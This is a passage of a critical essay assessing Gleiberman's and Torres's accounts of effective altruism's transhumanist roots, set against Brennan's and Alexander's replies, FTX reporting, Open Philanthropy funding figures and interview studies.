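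In the existential-risk form, advocates stressed danger instead, and here Gleiberman gives the central place to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom estimated that if humanity colonised the local supercluster of galaxies just one second sooner, more than 10<sup>29</sup> additional people would live. That looks like an argument for haste. But Bostrom went on to say that anyone who wants to maximise the expected number of worthwhile lives should care far more about avoiding a catastrophe that prevents colonisation altogether. A simple case shows why. Suppose a settled future would last a billion years with a steady population. Each year of delay costs a billionth of its value, while cutting the risk of losing it all by one percentage point gains a hundredth:

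0.01 × 10<sup>9</sup> years = 10<sup>7</sup> years.

On these figures, one percentage point of extra safety would be worth a delay of ten million years.

Gleiberman says that Bostrom set out "two seemingly incongruent paths", one towards faster technology and one towards safety, and that talk of safety protected the advocacy of technology. In Bostrom's arithmetic, however, safety outweighs speed by a huge margin. Gleiberman is right that on his view never building advanced AI could itself be a catastrophe, because existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. His argument allows an extremely long delay but not a permanent refusal, and people who don't want a space-faring future have no reason to accept that.

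Gleiberman borrows two ideas to explain why the safety message persuades people. *Inoculation* means admitting a project's flaws in advance to protect it from attack. *Speculative ethics*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's term, is the habit of sliding from an "if" to a "then", as in the argument that if a machine might one day surpass us, then governments must act now. More immediate problems then drop off the agenda. Her example is Bostrom's 2003 statement that nobody had grounds to dismiss the possibility of superhuman machines within fifty years, and that this possibility deserved serious attention. She takes this as advice to plan as if the machines will arrive. Bostrom's claim is weaker than that, since people give serious attention to many things they don't expect to happen.

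Inoculation is also hard to disprove, because transhumanists' praise of AI counts as promotion and their warnings count as a cleverer form of it. One way to tell a sincere warning from a tactical one is to look at what the people giving it fund. Gleiberman does this in the second half of the paper, where she lists Open Philanthropy grants to show that much of what is called safety research is ordinary applied research.

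Some of Gleiberman's examples don't fit, including $2.97 million for a brain-mapping group at MIT and $8.3 million for Irina Conboy's work on rejuvenation through blood dilution. The archived web addresses in Gleiberman's reference list show that Open Philanthropy filed the MIT grant and the earlier Conboy grants under scientific research, so it wasn't hiding any transhumanist interests it had behind safety.

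The $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017 is much better evidence. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under risks from advanced AI, and prominent effective altruists worked at OpenAI or sat on its board. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which, as Gleiberman says, started an industry-wide race to build larger models. Spending safety money on something that makes the danger worse is a serious failure, but she allows that such investments may have sped up harm "inadvertently". This weakens her main metaphor, because a Trojan horse needs somebody who knows what is inside.

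### Where the two histories differ

Bostrom and Yudkowsky are central to both accounts, but the accounts are not independent. In her first paper, Gleiberman credited Torres with pointing out the movement's transhumanist origins in 2020. In the second, she relied on Gebru in describing the harms of ChatGPT. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the authors had reached it separately.

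Gebru and Torres's history depends on eugenics, while Gleiberman's begins with the Extropians and doesn't rely on eugenics. Her history is easier to defend because it covers only a few decades and some of the same people were involved at both the beginning and the end. Bostrom, for instance, helped found the World Transhumanist Association and later worked with Ord.

They also differ about how the ideas spread. Gebru and Torres describe beliefs passing between overlapping communities, which can happen without anyone planning it, whereas Gleiberman describes a strategy and so needs evidence of decisions. Hughes's document is the right kind of evidence, since he openly recommends a change of presentation, but he was advising transhumanists about transhumanism ten years before effective altruism had its name. Gleiberman produces no comparable document in which effective altruism's founders decide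 to use it to promote transhumanism. She relies instead on personal links, saying that the movement's key architects were all "directly or peripherally involved in transhumanism". "Peripherally" could include someone who only read the same forums.

### What ancestry can prove

It is a *genetic fallacy* to conclude that a belief is false because of where it came from. Galton introduced the idea of correlation to statistics and also started the eugenics movement, but nobody rejects correlation for that reason. A genealogy can show who influenced whom and draw attention to assumptions that people inherited without examining them. But it can't show that advanced AI is harmless, or that the people who now worry about it want what Huxley wanted.

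A historian also has to choose which of an idea's origins to trace. Gleiberman calls longtermism "nothing more than a skillful rebranding" of transhumanitarianism, yet in a footnote she connects equal concern for future people with debates about justice between generations, citing the philosophers Derek Parfit and J.J.C. Smart. She adds that Smart anticipated much of transhumanism. Even so, a person could arrive at longtermism through those debates without wanting to live forever or upload a mind.

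A movement's intellectual history is more relevant when its current members behave like their predecessors. Torres calls transhumanism "liberal eugenics", a term for enhancement that people choose for themselves or their children. People condemn the older eugenics in large part because it was coercive, so Torres has to show that something objectionable remains without coercion. The evidence about living people supports this better than Huxley's presidency does. Torres cites a former effective altruist's report in Vox that the movement's leaders tested a scoring system in which members lost points for an IQ below 120, and also for working on global poverty. If the report is right, it counts against those leaders regardless of what Galton believed, but it is weak evidence against members who had no part in the scheme.

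### Brennan's reply

The bundle's best-known critic is Ozy Brennan, the blogger who objected in 2017 to introductions that played down AI. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Brennan concedes that the label can help outsiders. Republicans and Democrats seem to disagree about everything, Brennan argues, but a medieval peasant would notice that both accept elections and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. But Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths.

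Torres knows that "doomers" and "accelerationists" disagree, and presents them as two branches of one family. Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone taking part. An effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. This is a problem for the claim about root causes. It also limits what anyone can learn from the label, which doesn't show whether a TESCREAList would speed AI up or shut it down.

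Brennan also denies that the vast numbers have much practical effect. Few people, if any, have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance of dangerous AI, and those who work on it generally expect it within decades. Gleiberman's first paper supports Brennan here, since it quotes Scott Alexander arguing in 2022 that "longtermism" was a poor brand because AI might kill people now under fifty. She instead concludes from that debate that leaders pick whichever philosophy recruits best, and as evidence she quotes MacAskill's advice to promote various "memes" and see which ones catch on. But MacAskill specified memes "that we believe", so the quotation shows him choosing among sincere arguments according to their appeal.

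Brennan points out that Ord puts the chance of climate change causing human extinction at one in a thousand. Caring about future generations would give longtermists more reason than other people to act on that risk. They prioritize AI because they think it is more dangerous, so their disagreement with Torres is about facts.

The later part of the essay is weaker. Brennan attacks Torres for wanting to slow or halt technological innovation, and asks what would happen to premature babies who depend on machines. That may be a fair challenge to Torres's politics, but it is irrelevant to whether the seven ideologies belong together. Brennan also chose to deal mostly with Torres, and so doesn't answer the argument about untestable systems.

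Brennan is not a neutral observer. In her first paper, Gleiberman quotes Brennan as evidence and lists Asterisk, which published Brennan's claims, among the movement's own media. This is a reason to check the claims carefully, but dismissing them because of where they appeared would be another case of the genetic fallacy.

### Warnings and events since 2023

Gleiberman wrote in 2023 that effective altruists thought it wrong-headed to halt or ban work on superintelligent AI. Among those she cited was Nate Soares, who had written in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping us out. But in 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argued for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In June 2023 Torres had already discussed Yudkowsky's support for military strikes on data centres to delay AGI. Both men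 may still hope for a future in space, but they are campaigning to stop the technology, not promoting it, and by the arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste* they have a reason to wait a very long time.

The charge fits some funders better than others. Gleiberman's list of organisations that received money from effective altruist funders includes Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models, as well as institutes that only study the risks. Her case would have been stronger if she had limited it to people who finance or run AI companies.

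Her description of superintelligent AI as a speculative scenario has held up less well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. In March 2025 it reported that this length, measured mostly on software tasks, had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years and had reached about one hour. More than 25 of Bostrom's fifty years remain.

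Steady progress of this kind makes it harder to treat superhuman machines as a mere thought experiment, but it doesn't show that they would be dangerous. Human extinction is still a forecast, and Nordmann's worry about the problems that drop off the agenda still applies.

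## Reporting after FTX, funding figures and later fieldwork

Until November 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's best-known donor. He ran FTX, an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency. When it collapsed that month, more than $8 billion of customers' money was missing. Bankman-Fried had met MacAskill in 2013 as an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and MacAskill persuaded him that he could do the most good by taking a highly paid job in finance and giving the money away, which effective altruists call "earning to give". In 2017 Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, founded the trading firm Alameda Research to do this on a larger scale. FTX followed in 2019. Prosecutors said he took billions of dollars from FTX customers to pay for Alameda's trading, his own investments, political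 donations and charity. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him the following March.

Gleiberman published after FTX's collapse, but her argument doesn't depend on it. Most of her material predates it, and she was arguing against commentators who thought that money from billionaires such as Bankman-Fried and Musk had drawn the movement away from fighting poverty. The dates support her position, since Bankman-Fried set up his main charitable fund, the FTX Future Fund, in 2022, about six years after Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority.

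### The warnings about Bankman-Fried

Reporters can ask people what they said in private, which Gleiberman had decided not to do. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) drew on emails and other documents from the period and on interviews with seven people, some of whom spoke anonymously for fear of professional retaliation or legal trouble. According to these sources, Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky in 2018 that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, ignored basic accounting and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. That April, Alameda's other managers asked him to resign. When he refused, they left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

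MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions, citing an independent investigation then under way, and Karnofsky did not respond. TIME added that nobody had accused the movement's leaders of a crime, and that none of the people who warned them had foreseen fraud on such a scale.

In *Time article discussion*, a thread on the EA Forum, one member was already convinced that MacAskill had made a major error of judgement in backing Bankman-Fried, but questioned two statements by Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer. Bouscal had said that every other long-time effective altruist at the firm left over the same concerns, which seemed to overlook Caroline Ellison, who stayed and later ran it. Bouscal also recalled that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay on the phone, which the member found too vague to assess. That is a fair complaint, especially as Bouscal is a close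 friend of Mac Aulay and heard about the call from her.

None of this shows that anyone used poverty as bait. It bears more on Gleiberman's claim that a small circle runs the movement. One early Alameda employee said that Bankman-Fried's closeness to MacAskill discouraged people who hoped to work for EA organisations from speaking out. The Future Fund, which Beckstead ran, later gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in under nine months, including about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill. This is better evidence of hierarchy than the forum posts.

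The article also contains an example of the double vocabulary that Gleiberman describes. In an advertisement for FTX, Bankman-Fried said he was in crypto to make "the biggest global impact for good". When Musk was buying Twitter and asked MacAskill to vouch for Bankman-Fried as a possible partner, MacAskill replied that he was "very dedicated to making the long-term future of humanity go well". But an advertisement has little room to explain longtermism, and a donor trying to hide his interest in it would hardly have called his charity the Future Fund.

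The New Statesman (2023) described further crises in the year after FTX's collapse, including the reappearance of Bostrom's racist email. It quoted his apology, which said the email "does not accurately represent my views then, or now". That line weakens Torres's objection that Bostrom never withdrew the claim.

### Advisers in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The three senators working most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a fellow, and a fourth senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest, and critics feared that attention to long-term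 risks would distract Congress from rules to restrain technology companies now. Lazzaro called the influence covert, though a 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such salaries. The article included no reply from Open Philanthropy or the fellows.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in Congress, describes its aim more blandly in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), as supplying government with people who understand new technology. Gleiberman might well call that another glittering generality, but it could be accurate as well as vague, because Congress does need people who understand AI.

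In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) reported for the news site Semafor on several recently founded groups, using job listings, public filings, interviews and an unnamed source. Two of the groups did not reply to questions, but founders of others described their plans and funding. Some of the groups wanted limits on advanced AI models or tighter controls on chip exports to China. At least some companies would lose business under such policies, which fits poorly with Gleiberman's statement that "doing good" in core EA includes furthering the interests of the technology sector.

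One founder, Daniel Colson, had helped run a project to start an EA student group at every college, but by 2023 he was trying to distance himself from the movement. In 2015 Scott Alexander had advised effective altruists to be quiet about AI because it might put off recruits. Eight years later, after Bankman-Fried's arrest, effective altruism had become more embarrassing than AI.

Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, published a critical essay, "The Deaths of Effective Altruism", in Wired around the time of the sentencing. It added less new information than the investigations did. The member who shared it on the EA Forum, in *Leif Wenar's The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, said that none of its incidents were news but saw value in having them well told in one place, and later decided that there was probably not much reason to read it. GiveWell responded with a comment, and the philosopher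 Richard Pettigrew wrote a criticism that Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, called "rather sensible".

### The shell game

The closest public parallel to Gleiberman's argument is *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*, which the essayist Freddie deBoer wrote after Bankman-Fried's conviction. He points out that nobody objects to doing good effectively, so the phrase can't describe a distinctive philosophy. The distinctive features he finds are debates about whether termites are sentient, proposals to drive carnivores extinct, and a fixation on apocalyptic AI. He concludes that the parts of EA that are particular to it aren't commendable, though other parts are.

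DeBoer's argument resembles Gleiberman's account of glittering generalities. Both writers call EA a Trojan horse, though deBoer says it hides utilitarianism and Gleiberman says it hides transhumanism. DeBoer argues from the movement's definition of itself, so his objection would stand even if every member had been candid. Gleiberman says the ambiguity was deliberate, so she needs the forum posts as evidence. They also disagree about the movement's history. DeBoer says that people who wanted to buy mosquito nets "somehow" moved on to AI, while Gleiberman denies that the movement changed course.

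Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten. He defined EA as giving away a fixed share of your income, traditionally a tenth, or working for a charity; thinking hard about which causes matter most, preferably with some arithmetic; and actually doing both. He guessed that fewer than a tenth of people do the first, and fewer than a tenth of those do the second. Many alcoholics want to stop drinking, he wrote, but only some join Alcoholics Anonymous. He saw EA as similar, because it gives people pledges, friends and charity rankings that make it easier to act on what they already believe.

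This answers deBoer well, because many people can hold a belief that few act on. It is less useful against Gleiberman, who asks what members told newcomers. Alexander also concedes some of her case, saying he would call the philosophy "Systematic Altruism" if clarity mattered more than an attractive name. He jokes that the social network needs a separate name that traces it back to Ord, MacAskill and Bostrom, an origin Gleiberman would be unlikely to dispute.

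But Alexander also says he means to research charities every year, runs out of time, and usually gives to whichever one GiveWell ranks first. If he had thought of poverty relief only as bait, he would have had no reason to keep giving his own money to it.

### Where the money went

Gleiberman counts funders as part of core EA and says their decisions support her account of its priorities, so the size of their grants is a fair test of that account. The available totals cover different periods, and some combine different causes. The 2018 figures come from *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, a 2025 study by the social scientists Apolline Taillandier, Neil Stephens and Samantha Vanderslott. The latest total comes from *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), an annual review by the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient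 Giving.

| Period | Amount | Use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Over $140 million | Donations that GiveWell directed to its recommended charities | Taillandier and colleagues |
| 2018 | Over $170 million | Open Philanthropy grants for AI risk, pandemics, criminal justice and animal welfare | Taillandier and colleagues |
| 2022 | $350 million | Open Philanthropy's support for GiveWell | Chappell |
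| 2022 | Over $160 million | FTX Future Fund grants to effective altruist causes | TIME |
| Up to October 2023 | Over $330 million | Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk | Matsakis |
| 2024 | $87 million | Open Philanthropy's support for GiveWell's recommended charities | Berger |

Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in 2015. On these figures, it gave GiveWell more in 2022 alone than it had spent on AI risk in about eight years. Funding GiveWell on that scale would be a very expensive way to attract recruits.

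Taillandier and colleagues give a similar total for AI safety research, more than $270 million between 2016 and 2023, but they assign $211 million of it to a single centre at Berkeley. The Berkeley figure is probably a mistake, because adding their figures for OpenAI and Yudkowsky's institute would leave only about $15 million for everyone else.

By 2024, support for GiveWell's charities had fallen to about a quarter of the 2022 figure, but the money did not necessarily go to AI. Open Philanthropy also started a fund against lead poisoning, which raised $104 million from several donors to spend over four years, and paid for work on tuberculosis, snakebite and sickle cell disease. Berger gives no total for AI in 2024 to compare with these sums. He also warns that the public grants database is becoming less accurate because it generally leaves out money from other donors, who provided about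 15 per cent of the funds that year. Tracing the movement's money as Gleiberman did will therefore miss more of it than before.

She could reply that spending doesn't measure what leaders care about most. A bed-net charity can spend a large donation quickly, but Alexander put the number of AI safety researchers at a few hundred, perhaps a thousand, so even a funder who ranked AI first might have struggled to spend as much on it. This is a reasonable defence of her claim about leaders' priorities, but not of the stronger claim that poverty work was merely a first step in converting recruits. Open Philanthropy says it funds both because of *worldview diversification*, which means dividing its money among several moral outlooks instead of committing it all to one.

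The movement's own surveys give her some support on a third measure, recruitment. She cites a 2017 survey by the EA organisation Rethink Charity, which reported that AI seemed more appealing to members "with time and further exposure". In 2011 the anonymous forum user utilitymonster had guessed that Giving What We Can's "hardcore" members, and 10 to 15 per cent of its general membership, were heavily interested in existential risk. Both suggest that interest in AI rises with involvement.

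But a survey comparing new members with old ones cannot show whether people who stay change their minds or people who prefer poverty relief leave. Gleiberman herself says that many of those who resisted the emphasis on AI seem to have drifted away after 2018. Such a survey also cannot distinguish people persuaded by a good argument from people misled by a recruiter.

By 2024 students could start working on catastrophic risks without ever hearing about global health charities, a route missing from Gleiberman's funnel. Open Philanthropy had one programme for groups that raise money for those charities or give career advice, and a separate team that paid for courses, coaching and mentoring for people who wanted to work on catastrophic risks. One training scheme it supports, MATS, takes more than 100 aspiring AI safety researchers a year.

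### A change of mind or a change of message

Karnofsky is the hardest case for both histories. In 2011, while GiveWell was known for its poverty charities, he explained that he would not recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's institute because few people who should have been better able to judge than he was endorsed its mission and its ability to carry it out. But Taillandier and colleagues quote him agreeing "with many of [its] most controversial views", including that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, so he took the danger seriously much earlier than a simple story of later conversion would suggest.

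He reversed that decision in 2015, after an informal investigation and the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He had concluded that there was no established field of experts to defer to, and that hardly anyone had thought about the problem more than Bostrom and the institute's staff. He seems to have really changed his mind, though more about whom to trust than about whether AI was dangerous. If he had been secretly committed to AI safety all along, he would have had little reason to turn the institute down.

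Organisations are now more open about AI. Berger gives it a section of his review, alongside accounts of clean water and caged hens, and argues that rapid progress has vindicated Karnofsky's 2016 forecast of at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. In 2025 the careers service 80,000 Hours shifted its work further towards AI. Gleiberman can fairly call this a change of message, since by 2022 the service's top recommended careers were already in AI, pandemic prevention, building the movement and forecasting. Yet someone who gave advanced AI a 10 per cent chance in 2016 would have had good reason to take it more seriously by 2025. Both explanations could be true, and the shift at 80,000 Hours is weak evidence for choosing between them.

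### Three causes compared

Taillandier and colleagues interviewed people, which Gleiberman had avoided. They combined three projects begun separately. Vanderslott had interviewed 55 scientists, officials and aid workers about neglected tropical diseases. Stephens had interviewed 76 people about cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells, and had observed the field since 2010. Taillandier had interviewed 46 people in EA, existential risk research and transhumanism. The three then added 40 interviews and compared the cases to examine how effective altruists decide what is worth funding.

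Effective altruists' spending on tropical diseases went mostly to distributing existing treatments. They also changed which diseases counted as neglected. Campaigners had used the word for diseases that received less attention than HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. In a 2015 analysis for Giving What We Can, Max Dalton grouped all of these diseases together, arguing that the big three were underfunded too. Dalton, who later became director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, had no earlier experience in the field.

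Cultured meat had no results to measure. Animal Charity Evaluators called its own estimate of one group's cost-effectiveness too speculative and thought competitive products might be 10 to 70 years away, but it gave high ratings to two organisations promoting the technology. Moral argument mattered even more in the case for AI safety. One computer science student had doubted that case because it seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. Population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, convinced him.

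The evidence therefore gets thinner as the focus moves from bed nets to AI, much as it does in Gleiberman's table of double meanings. Some interviewees supported her in other ways. A researcher at Open Philanthropy described "a little bit of a disconnect" between the leadership, which had moved towards existential risk, and the rest of the community. Another, at Bostrom's institute, saw EA as a continuation of transhumanism "in a much wider sense".

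Taillandier and colleagues nevertheless explain the movement's changes differently. In all three areas, they found people arguing over priorities and doubting their own numbers. Some wanted to bet on technological breakthroughs and others preferred steady, measurable progress, and the balance shifted as they argued. They describe this diversity of views as "far from unacknowledged" and as central to the movement's rhetoric. If that is right, the changes can be explained without assuming a strategy behind them.

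The study can't settle the matter, because it doesn't cover what newcomers heard. A first-year student might never learn of worldview diversification, even if Open Philanthropy explains it at length on its website. But the interviews cast doubt on one of Gleiberman's choices of method. She had expected members to be less candid with a researcher than with each other, yet one member told the interviewers that EA was committed to evidence and that people had "gotten tired of that level of rigour, frankly".
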